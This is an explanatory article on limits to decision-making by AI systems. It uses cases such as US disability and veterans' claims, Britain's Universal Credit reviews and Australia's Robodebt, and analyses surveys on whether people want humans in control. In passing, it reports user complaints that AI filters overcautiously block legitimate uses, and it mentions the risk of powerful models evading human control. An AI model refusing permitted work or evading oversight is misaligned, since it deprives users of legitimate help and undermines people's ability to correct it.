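# Limits on decision-making by AI systems, and the difference between controlling AI and depending on it

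## What it means for an AI system to make a decision

Limits on decision-making by AI systems are the technical and legal rules that determine which choices software may make alone and which need a person. They can apply when a welfare agency uses software to check who qualifies for a payment, when a bank uses it to score loan applicants, or when an assistant program books a flight for its owner. Each of these may involve an automated decision, which is a choice affecting someone that a system makes without a person weighing the case.

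Control over an AI system is easy to confuse with dependence on it. Control is the authority and practical ability to understand, direct, correct and stop the system in time. Dependence is the loss that a person or organisation would suffer without the system, given the remaining alternatives. For example, an agency can have full legal control over a system that it could no longer work without.

A decision usually has several parts, and software may do some of them and not others. Treating the decision as a single event makes it hard to assess both people's control over AI and their dependence on it.

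### One claim in four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used way to break decisions into parts, drawn from research on how people work with machines. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each class can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between classes within one system. The question of whether a decision is automated therefore usually needs a separate answer for each class.

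An imaginary warehouse worker in Ohio injures her back and applies to the US Social Security Administration for disability benefits. The agency described how such a claim is handled at a workshop it sponsored, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026). A local field office takes her application and checks the non-medical conditions, such as her work record. A state office then gathers evidence from her doctors. This gathering stage is already partly automatic, because some records arrive through an automated data exchange. Others come through an upload portal, by post or by fax.

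Next, someone has to understand the file. It can run past 1,000 pages, with around 80% of the material unstructured, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). Some state examiners use a program called IMAGEN, which processes the language of the records and shows them the key medical evidence. Separate predictive models select certain claims for a fast track.

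An examiner then makes the choice by working through up to five questions. Is she earning more than $1,690 a month (the 2026 threshold for people who are not blind)? Does she have a severe impairment that has lasted or should last at least twelve months, or that will probably end in death? Does it match, or equal in severity, a condition on the agency's list of impairments that qualify by themselves? If not, can she still do her old job? If she can't, could she adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience? The last question leaves a good deal more to judgement than the first, which is close to arithmetic.

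The claim then returns to the field office, which carries out the choice by processing and paying the benefit. If the state office refuses the claim, she can ask it to reconsider and later appeal to a federal administrative law judge. At that level, a program named Insight checks draft opinions for weaknesses and inconsistencies, so software reviews the person's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

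In this claim, software does some of the gathering and analysis, and a person chooses, though that division may change. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes planned tools that would flag possible problems in the reasons for a decision and give adjudicators feedback as they work. The examiner would still make the choice, but software would be much more closely involved in it.

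The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can decide claims without human involvement in one programme, which makes monthly payments to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from scanned death certificates and applications, applies fixed rules, produces a decision, authorises the payment and notifies the claimant. This does not require machine learning, since staff wrote the rules and programmers turned them into code.

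The system can grant a claim but can't refuse one, and it sends any claim it can't grant to staff. This protects survivors from being refused by a machine, but not from other errors. The Inspector General's office estimated that the system issued about 8,100 automated decisions between September 2023 and August 2024, and that at least 8,000 of the decisions or their letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. Most of these deficiencies were poor explanations, such as incomplete summaries of evidence, and the evidence supported most of the grants. But at least 2% involved errors that led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. In one case, the public radio station WFDD (2026) reported, the veteran had a service-connected diagnosis of hypertension, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. The system wrongly treated the death as service-connected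 and, because no one checked its work between stages, granted the claim.

The same department handles veterans' own disability claims differently. A VA official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The article also reported that 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were in the evidence-gathering phase. If that is where claims wait, the department could shorten the queue considerably by automating evidence gathering and still leave the decisions to employees.

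Automating only an early stage of a decision can still do harm, because early stages involve choices too. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps pick which claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff decide what happens to the payment, so the department can truthfully say that the model does not decide anyone's benefit. But the model helps decide who goes through an intrusive check. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, though that figure covers reviews in general and does not measure the new model's performance.

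### When a recommendation is the decision

Suppose the Ohio examiner's screen showed the word "deny" beside the evidence, with a confidence score. The examiner would still formally choose, but if every examiner accepted every suggestion, the recommendations would in effect be the decisions, because the agency could remove the examiners without changing any claimant's result.

Perfect agreement between an examiner and an AI system doesn't show who is making the decision. An examiner who works through each file and finds the system right every time leaves the same record as one who clicks "accept" before reading. They would respond differently to a wrong recommendation, but a log of cases where they agreed with the system doesn't show that. An agency could find out by adding cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, or by asking examiners to write down their own answer before they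 see the system's.

How much effort it takes to disagree with a system also matters. In a letter to the Social Security Administration about tools including IMAGEN and Insight, US senators Wyden and Crapo asked what additional actions reviewers must take if they depart from a system's recommendation. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, an examiner with forty files to clear has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the claimant's case.

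A high volume of cases can have a similar effect. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes insurance reviewers who concentrate on the most complex cases, check the lower-risk recommendations for irregularities and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a timestamp. An insurer could therefore have a reviewer's name on every denial but very little human judgement in most of them. The article comes from a vendor in that market, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how common the practice is.

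### In, on and out of the loop

Designers and regulators usually describe a person's position as *in*, *on* or *out of the loop*, where the loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. When a system prepares a letter refusing a disability claim, an examiner in the loop must approve the letter before it goes out. If he is on the loop, the letter goes out unless he stops it. If he is out of the loop, it goes out without his involvement.

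The practical difference between being in the loop and being on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If the examiner is ill that week, the decision is delayed if he is in the loop, but the refusal takes effect if he is on it. Being on the loop therefore requires more of a person than it may seem to, because he has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the deadline. If the deadline is too short for that, he is effectively out of the loop.

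When the system grants a survivor's claim, no VA staff take part in the decision. Quality reviewers check automated decisions afterwards, but the VA Office of Inspector General found their checklist less rigorous than the one for claims that staff process. The arrangement also fits poorly with what Congress wanted. The PACT Act of 2022, a law on veterans' benefits, required the department to explain how its modernisation plan would respect the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". According to the Inspector General's office, the plan did not fully explain that these grants were already automated from end to end.

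A person may be in the loop at one stage of a decision and not at another. The Social Security examiner is in the loop when he decides the claim, but he may not see how software ranked the evidence he reads. If the software ranks the one scan that matters so low that it appears on page 840, he can judge the claim freely and still get it wrong.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without a human operator's control. System autonomy is how much a system may choose and do without a person's instruction or approval. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to decide and act on their own values and reasons. Giving a system more autonomy doesn't necessarily reduce a person's autonomy, though using the same word for both can suggest that it does.

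The philosopher Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, argues that there is no inherent trade-off. She splits personal autonomy into two requirements, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are their own and not the product of manipulation. Agency means that they can carry out their choices and have meaningful options to choose from.

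Prunkl points out that AI systems can undermine or support a person's authenticity. One system may feed a person manipulative content, while another may help a doctor notice a bias in her own reasoning. The effect depends on the system's design and how people use it, and the system's degree of autonomy alone does not determine it.

Agency is the harder case because handing over a task looks like giving something up. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she delegated willingly, knew what she was delegating, and doesn't have to eat what he buys. The same reasoning applies to software with little change.

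Prunkl then asks what would follow if Sarah had no time at all and could not have done without John. She answers that depending on others can't by itself defeat autonomy, because people rely so much on electricity and on each other that hardly anyone would then be autonomous. For autonomy to survive, she argues, the dependence must be legitimate and morally defensible. That seems right, but it leaves open how to tell a defensible dependence from an indefensible one, and Sarah is clearly in a weaker position if she cannot refuse.

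Prunkl accepts that autonomous systems can damage personal autonomy, and that some of the risks may grow as their use spreads. She claims only that the systems' own "autonomy" is not the reason for the damage. A crude scoring formula with no freedom of action can end someone's chance of getting a mortgage, while an assistant with wide discretion over train times may simply save its owner time.

### Decisions made for people and about them

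The mortgage and train examples also differ in who handed over the decision, which matters more for what follows. The traveller delegated her own decision, giving the choice to another agent while keeping the right to take it back. In the mortgage case, the lender chose to automate a decision about the applicant. The lender can withdraw the system, but the applicant can't.

Many statements of principle don't make clear which humans should control a decision. Prunkl notes that Floridi and Cowls, two writers on AI ethics, want humans to choose freely which decisions they delegate to AI and to be able to reverse that choice. She finds it unclear which humans they mean. If "humans" means operators, a bank satisfies the principle whenever its managers can switch the scoring system off. The bank would have to do much more if the word includes the people it scores. Prunkl includes automated loan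 decisions among her examples of systems that can undermine autonomy, because they can seriously narrow an applicant's options.

Welfare decisions belong in the second group. A traveller who distrusts her booking assistant can stop using it, but people who object to welfare decisions often have to do so from outside the system. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement went to court over the automated vetting of applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, and that the government has appealed. In Australia, Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) objects that the algorithm the government plans to use to determine disability funding still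 lacks validation and the approval of the TGA, the country's medical products regulator.

Some AI systems carry out a task for one person and, in doing so, make decisions about others. When a manager has an AI assistant sort job applications, she delegates one of her own tasks, and the result is a decision about every applicant.

### From answering questions to taking actions

Until recently, most people used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to get answers to questions. In terms of the four stages, such a model might gather and analyse information and even suggest a choice, but the user had to carry it out. An AI agent can carry out the choice itself, because developers connect the model to tools, which are functions it can call to fetch information from other software or send information to it. If a user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, a chatbot might list airlines, while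 an agent with the right tools can search for flights, compare them, pick one and pay for it.

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that people use it for a system that merely calls a tool, for one that pursues a goal over many steps, and for one that adapts its behaviour over time. OpenAI emphasizes the result, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Under both companies' definitions, an agent works towards a goal someone has given it and decides at least some of the steps itself.

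The change matters most when the system makes a mistake. A reader can catch a wrong answer before relying on it, but a wrong action may already have spent money by the time anyone notices. Users are also sometimes unsure what to expect from an agent. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it an instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

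## What people say when asked who should decide

Many people who use AI do not want it to make important decisions about them. Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* summarises the results. The survey covered decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure, and fewer than one respondent in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and 27% used AI every day.

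### An aid, or nothing at all

Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, concludes that people are "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" as long as it doesn't make the final call. But many seem uncomfortable even with that. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions and 26% with parole decisions, while across the five kinds of decision, 45% to 54% say that nobody should use AI at all. In hiring and parole, then, more people reject any use of AI than accept it as an aid, even when a person makes the final decision.

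"Assist" could also mean several things, such as sorting medical records for a disability examiner or showing her the word "deny" beside them. Someone who accepts the first may well object to the second.

People seem more willing to accept AI in the early stages of a decision. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. 70% said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefits claims, and 61% said the same of identifying suspects in a crime. In both tasks, a person can still decide what happens to whoever the system picks out. But these figures include people who wanted AI to have only a small role, and no more than about a third wanted it to have a big role in any task on the list. Respondents may not have considered that a search for fraud also determines who faces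 an intrusive check, as with Universal Credit in Britain.

The two surveys differ in quality. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. The Rutgers researchers used an online nonprobability sample, in which volunteers fill quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and then reweighted the answers to match the population. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who answer online surveys may be more at ease with software than their neighbours, in which case true reluctance would be higher. The Rutgers percentages could easily be a few points off, but they are very unlikely to be so far off that a majority actually supports AI making the final call.

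### Doubting the machine and objecting to it

A person might refuse to let AI decide because she thinks it would decide badly, or because she wants a human to decide even if the AI would do it well. Better software could remove the first objection but not the second.

The first kind of doubt is common. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April, and asked them to compare AI with people who do various tasks professionally. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better", and "much worse" with "somewhat worse". The remaining respondents were unsure.

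| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% |
| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 12% | 58% |

Half the respondents thought AI was worse than professionals at choosing job candidates, which could explain much of the resistance to automated hiring. Only 17% expected AI to be better than professionals at this in ten years, and 13% expected it to be better at judging court cases.

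Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for providing medical advice. The share hardly changed for hiring recommendations. This may be because people regard meeting and listening to a candidate as part of hiring well, so they would not count a more accurate prediction as a complete improvement.

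Perceived ability also matters at work. In November and December 2025, YouGov ran an online survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States for Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models. Respondents were more willing to have AI involved in a task when they thought it was good at that task. But nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even on research and data analysis, which were among the tasks they thought it did best.

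For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 US adults, using random dialling, from 19 to 23 March 2026. It asked whose reading of a medical scan they would want if AI were proven to read scans more accurately than a person. Only 3% chose the AI's alone, while 14% chose a human's alone and 81% chose both together.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes this as a sign of how little people trust AI. He may be right, but respondents could also have accepted that the AI is more accurate than a human and still expected a second reader to catch some of its mistakes. They weren't told how the AI alone compares with the AI and a human together. Only the 14% who chose the human alone were clearly giving up accuracy to keep a person. Respondents also weren't told whose reading counts if the human and the AI disagree, so the 81% may not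 all want a human to have the final say.

In the same poll, 80% of respondents said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, while 15% said they would be willing. Among white-collar workers, 88% were opposed, as were 81% of blue-collar workers. Respondents had no information about how well the program would do the job, so the result could reflect either kind of objection.

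People are more divided over military decisions than over hiring. When YouGov asked whom they trusted more to make decisions about the use of deadly force, 53% of respondents chose military leaders, 3% chose the AI systems that the US military uses, 16% trusted both equally and 28% weren't sure. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it.

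### What changes the preference

Surveys can show that people prefer a human decision, but experiments are better at showing why, because researchers can change one condition at a time. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first watched the model make some wrong forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. People apparently lose confidence in software faster than in a human who makes the same kind of mistake.

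In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. Participants were considerably more willing to use the model if they could change its output, and the size of the change allowed made little difference. Letting people make small adjustments could therefore help get them to use an accurate model. But an organisation could also win acceptance for a system by offering an override that makes people feel more in control but is too small to affect most results.

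Other experiments found a preference for software. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked participants to estimate quantities, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answers. Participants moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

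These findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail just beforehand, and in the advice experiments they chose the final answer themselves. The questions also had correct answers. Many of the decisions in the Rutgers survey partly concern what someone deserves, and a parole decision can't be checked against a measurement.

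People seem to have a separate objection to machines making moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) presented medical, legal, military and driving cases to participants, who preferred a human decision-maker even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray traced this preference to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion but did not remove it. This fits the Rutgers results fairly well, since support rises when AI only assists, but a large group still doesn't want it used at all.

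### Whether people act on what they say

People's behaviour seems at first to contradict their answers. Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist there, called the contradiction "striking".

The contradiction may be smaller than he suggests. A person can use a chatbot to find a topic's main arguments and then check the parts that matter, which doesn't require much trust. She can also let an assistant choose her restaurant and still object when a bank lets software decide who gets a loan. The restaurant is her own decision, and she can change it. Pew Research Center found that 73% of Americans would let AI assist them with day-to-day activities at least a little, but only 13% would let it assist a lot. In the same survey,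 about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had.

People do not always choose to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use it, so their use is poor evidence of what they would prefer.

A proper test would give people a real choice. A lender could offer applicants a decision by software today or by a loan officer next week, and record which they picked. It could then vary the wait or the error rate to measure how strongly they prefer a human decision. Most of the surveys here include no drawback to the human option, so they can't show how many people would still want it if it were slower or more expensive. Similarly, someone who told Quinnipiac's interviewer that she would never work for an AI supervisor might reconsider after three months without a job.

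Applicants rarely get to choose between a human decision and an automated one, and they may not know that software was involved. About three-quarters of the Rutgers respondents wanted disclosure when AI evaluates workers, job applicants or students, or makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Without disclosure, people who strongly prefer a human decision cannot act on that preference. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues come closer to testing this choice because participants had money at stake, but they were choosing a forecaster to earn a small bonus, not choosing who would make a decision about them.

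### Polls on keeping humans in control

Support looks even broader when pollsters ask about human control in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. About eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents can easily call several goals important, so comparing the goals is more useful than looking at one figure alone. About as many gave the same importance to protecting the workforce, but only about half gave it to promoting technological innovation.

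This is also a different question from the one about loans and parole. The article links this question to the risk that powerful models could evade human control and harm people. Someone might worry a lot about that risk and not object to a bank's scoring formula, or the reverse.

Campaign groups often ask people to choose between two opposing statements. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, did this in *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. In the broadest pair, the first statement described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies accountable for harm. The second described fast progress with few heavy rules, in which markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%.

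The institute presents this as 80% support for keeping humans in charge, but the first statement also contains at least five other things a voter might want. A parent who cares only about children's safety would choose it, and so would someone whose main concern is privacy, so we can't tell from the result which part attracted them.

In a narrower pair of options about control, 77% preferred that AI stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems when needed, while 11% preferred giving AI more independence for speed and scale. The two options can overlap, since a company can give an AI agent a great deal of independence and keep the power to stop it. A respondent who wanted both would have to choose one. So the 77% may include people who would delegate anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything.

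The poll still shows that the preference isn't limited to one party, since 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the first statement in the broad pair. The institute also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, such as questions about politicians who don't exist. If it asked the same pairs every year, a change in the answers would be informative even though the wording favours one side. The poll can't show how much speed or money people would give up for human control, because the first statement doesn't mention giving up either.

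### Fear of dependence

In the YouGov survey, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would reduce human oversight of decision-making, and almost as many (77%) that it would make people more dependent on technology. The two concerns can have different remedies. Requiring a person to approve every loan would address the first, but that person might still be unable to assess a loan without the software.

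Anthropic's large survey asked about a more specific fear, that AI will leave people unable to think for themselves, which the company calls cognitive dependency. About 56% of respondents were worried about this, and only job loss worried more people, at 64%. Anthropic counted everyone who chose at least the second point on a five-point scale as worried, so the 56% includes people who were only somewhat worried.

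The company also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, which is close to asking directly how much they depend on it. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry.

Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. Another possibility is that worried people avoid AI and therefore have little to lose. Heavier users in the survey did worry less: 46% of those who used AI daily at work worried about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it there. Experience may have reassured the daily users, or they may have been less worried to begin with. Surveying people only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

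The two questions also measure different things. A translator who has organised her whole week around an AI tool would find losing it tomorrow very disruptive, even if she translates as well as ever. A student who has stopped working through problems himself might expect no disruption, because he hasn't noticed the change. To find out whether people's abilities decline, researchers need to test their performance rather than rely on their predictions.

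Anthropic's other study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, let people describe their worries in their own words. In one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users and asked whether AI could develop in any way contrary to their vision or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could count towards several. Loss of human autonomy and agency came up in 21.9% of interviews, and cognitive atrophy, such as losing skills or critical thinking, in 16.3%. These percentages are lower than those in the survey partly because the users had no list of harms to tick.

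The autonomy category combines several distinct worries, including AI making decisions without oversight and humans becoming passive. AI making decisions without oversight is a loss of control over a system, whereas a person could become passive while keeping full control if they stopped exercising it. A student in Japan described something in between, saying of the line between their own thinking and the AI's that "it feels like Claude is drawing the line".

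In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 46% of those who mentioned cognitive atrophy as a concern had seen it first-hand, in themselves or others, which makes the fear look less hypothetical than the survey suggested. Teachers were especially likely to have seen it (24%), probably in their students, while only 4% of tradespeople had.

In 11.7% of interviews, users had the opposite complaint, that AI is or will be too restricted, for example by excessive safety measures or filters that block legitimate uses. They also want people to decide, but by "people" they mean users, and they object to limits set by the developer. A rule that stops an AI system from acting can leave the user with less say over her own task. Pollsters who ask only whether "humans" should be in control can't detect this disagreement.

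Anthropic ran both studies and has a commercial interest in their subject. It chose the questions, and its own model interviewed the users and classified their answers. The finding that dependence is mostly a fear about the future is convenient for a company that sells AI. But YouGov did the survey's fieldwork, and Anthropic also published unflattering results, including that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviews are also biased because the participants already found AI useful enough to keep using it and were asked about their hopes before their concerns.

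### Views outside the United States

All the polls and surveys above questioned people in the United States. The 81,000 interviews covered 159 countries and 70 languages. Unreliability, the economy and human autonomy were the top worries in virtually every region. Users in East Asia mentioned cognitive atrophy more often than the global average (18%) and surveillance less often than users anywhere else (7%). In Western Europe, 17% mentioned surveillance and privacy. North Americans were unusually concerned about gaps in AI governance (18%).

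Users in poorer regions were more likely to have no concerns. The share was 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in both Central and South Asia, about double the 8% in North America and 9% in Western Europe. Anthropic suggests that the risk to jobs may feel abstract where AI hasn't yet visibly entered daily work, and that its users are likely to be early adopters excited about new technology.

That second point makes it risky to treat these users as representative of their countries. About 2,000 of the interviews were with people in Sub-Saharan Africa, all of whom had a Claude account. Someone who uses AI to start a business in Johannesburg may have little in common with an applicant for a Social Relief of Distress grant whose claim was vetted by an automated system without anyone asking her opinion.

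## Reasons to keep a decision with a person, and reasons to hand it over

Surveys show that many people want a person to make important decisions about them, but surveys can't show whether those people are right to want this. If software would make fewer mistakes, insisting on a person could mean that more people are wrongly refused a benefit or held in jail.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He described deciding as a kind of calculation, which a programmer could in principle write instructions for. Choosing requires judgement, which comes from living a human life and lets people weigh things that share no common unit, such as a family's grief and a hospital's budget. Because computers have not lived such a life, Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give them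 tasks that demand wisdom, even if a computer could complete them.

But many official decisions involve little choosing. Checking whether a disability claimant earns more than $1,690 a month is a calculation, even when a person does it. An examiner with forty files to clear may have no time for the judgement that Weizenbaum wanted to protect. His distinction is more useful for working out which parts of a decision need a person than for arguing that a person should make the whole decision.

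### Someone must answer for the decision

The argument from answerability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an authority harms someone, somebody must be able to explain the decision, put it right and face the consequences.
2. Software can't face consequences.
3. Therefore a person must make the decision.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case behind this argument. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. An automated process took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported,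 and demanded money back if they failed to.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then went on benefit for the second half, when she earned nothing and correctly reported no income. The process would correctly calculate her average over the year as A$500 a fortnight, but wrongly treat her as having hidden A$500 in each of the thirteen fortnights she was on benefit. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

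Officials had averaged incomes before, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in the legal magazine LSJ. Compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the report's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The new scheme moved most of the process online. It aimed to reduce, and preferably "obviate", human involvement at the department, according to another passage of the report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Officers therefore no longer looked at the individual file before the department raised a debt. The work passed to recipients, who might have to find evidence of their earnings from as far back as 2010.

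The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by a former judge, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that the averaging was often inaccurate and did not follow the method social security law required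 for calculating income.

The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, one had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and in 2017 the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

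Robodebt supports the premise that someone must be answerable, but it doesn't show that a person must make each decision. People chose the averaging rule, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the Department of Social Services had advised that it was unlawful. A person can answer for a whole system without deciding every case, as a factory manager answers for products she never touches. The Commission took roughly this approach in its two recommendations on automated decisions. It asked for a clear path to review, plain explanations, rules that independent experts can inspect, and a body to audit the systems, but it didn't ask for a person to make each decision.

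Establishing who is responsible for a system's decisions can still be slow and difficult. The findings about the two officials came more than a decade after Cabinet's committee approved the scheme. An officer who has to sign each debt notice can be questioned about it that week, but she can explain the decision only if she had time to read the file.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a political statement, similarly holds that organisations must not be able to use AI to escape legal responsibility, and that after an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. Its listed endorsers include Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The agreement is broad partly because the principles are short. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute,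 noted that some of the liability provisions would need more detail before they could become policy.

### A hearing and reasons

People affected by a serious decision should be able to put their case and learn the reasons for the outcome. If only a human decision-maker can listen and respond, a person must decide.

A hearing can change the result, because the person affected may have information the system lacks. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because an official took the trouble to look into the result. A hearing may also matter to someone who still loses, because it treats her as a person whose account deserves an answer.

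Language models have made it less clear that only people can respond to what a claimant says, because they can read a statement and write reasons that address it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to use such a tool on disputed claims for unemployment benefits. The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

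A claimant in Nevada would still get a hearing and written reasons, but the reasons might not explain the decision. A model can write a plausible justification for a result it reached in some other way. If the claimant disproves the stated reason, she may not have addressed what caused the refusal. A referee who reads the evidence could catch this, but would probably need more than five minutes.

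### Unusual cases

Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case it will apply to. A person can notice when a case is one nobody foresaw, so a person should be able to set the rule aside.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knew that he had just broken his leg would ignore the formula.

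Meehl was nevertheless a leading advocate of formulas. People allowed to depart from a rule can see broken legs where there are none, and each mistaken exception adds an error the rule would have avoided. Lawmakers also sometimes deliberately exclude extra facts. Huq compares a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction to drive reasonably. A driver's unusual skill could matter under the instruction but not under the limit.

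An agency can also apply the rule to ordinary cases and send unusual ones to staff. This works only if the system can identify them. The US system for claims by veterans' survivors granted one pulmonary hypertension claim instead of sending it to staff, because it failed to distinguish that condition from hypertension.

### The same mistake everywhere

Different people tend to make different mistakes. An applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects can try another, but if every lender uses the same software, they may all make the same mistake.

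Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is one in 100,000. If all five use one system with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, but the shared system shuts far more good applicants out completely.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that shared software can also hurt the organisations that use it. In the model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them with its own evaluators or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's evaluators, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. But when they all do, candidates no longer get an independent second evaluation, and the average quality of the people hired can fall.

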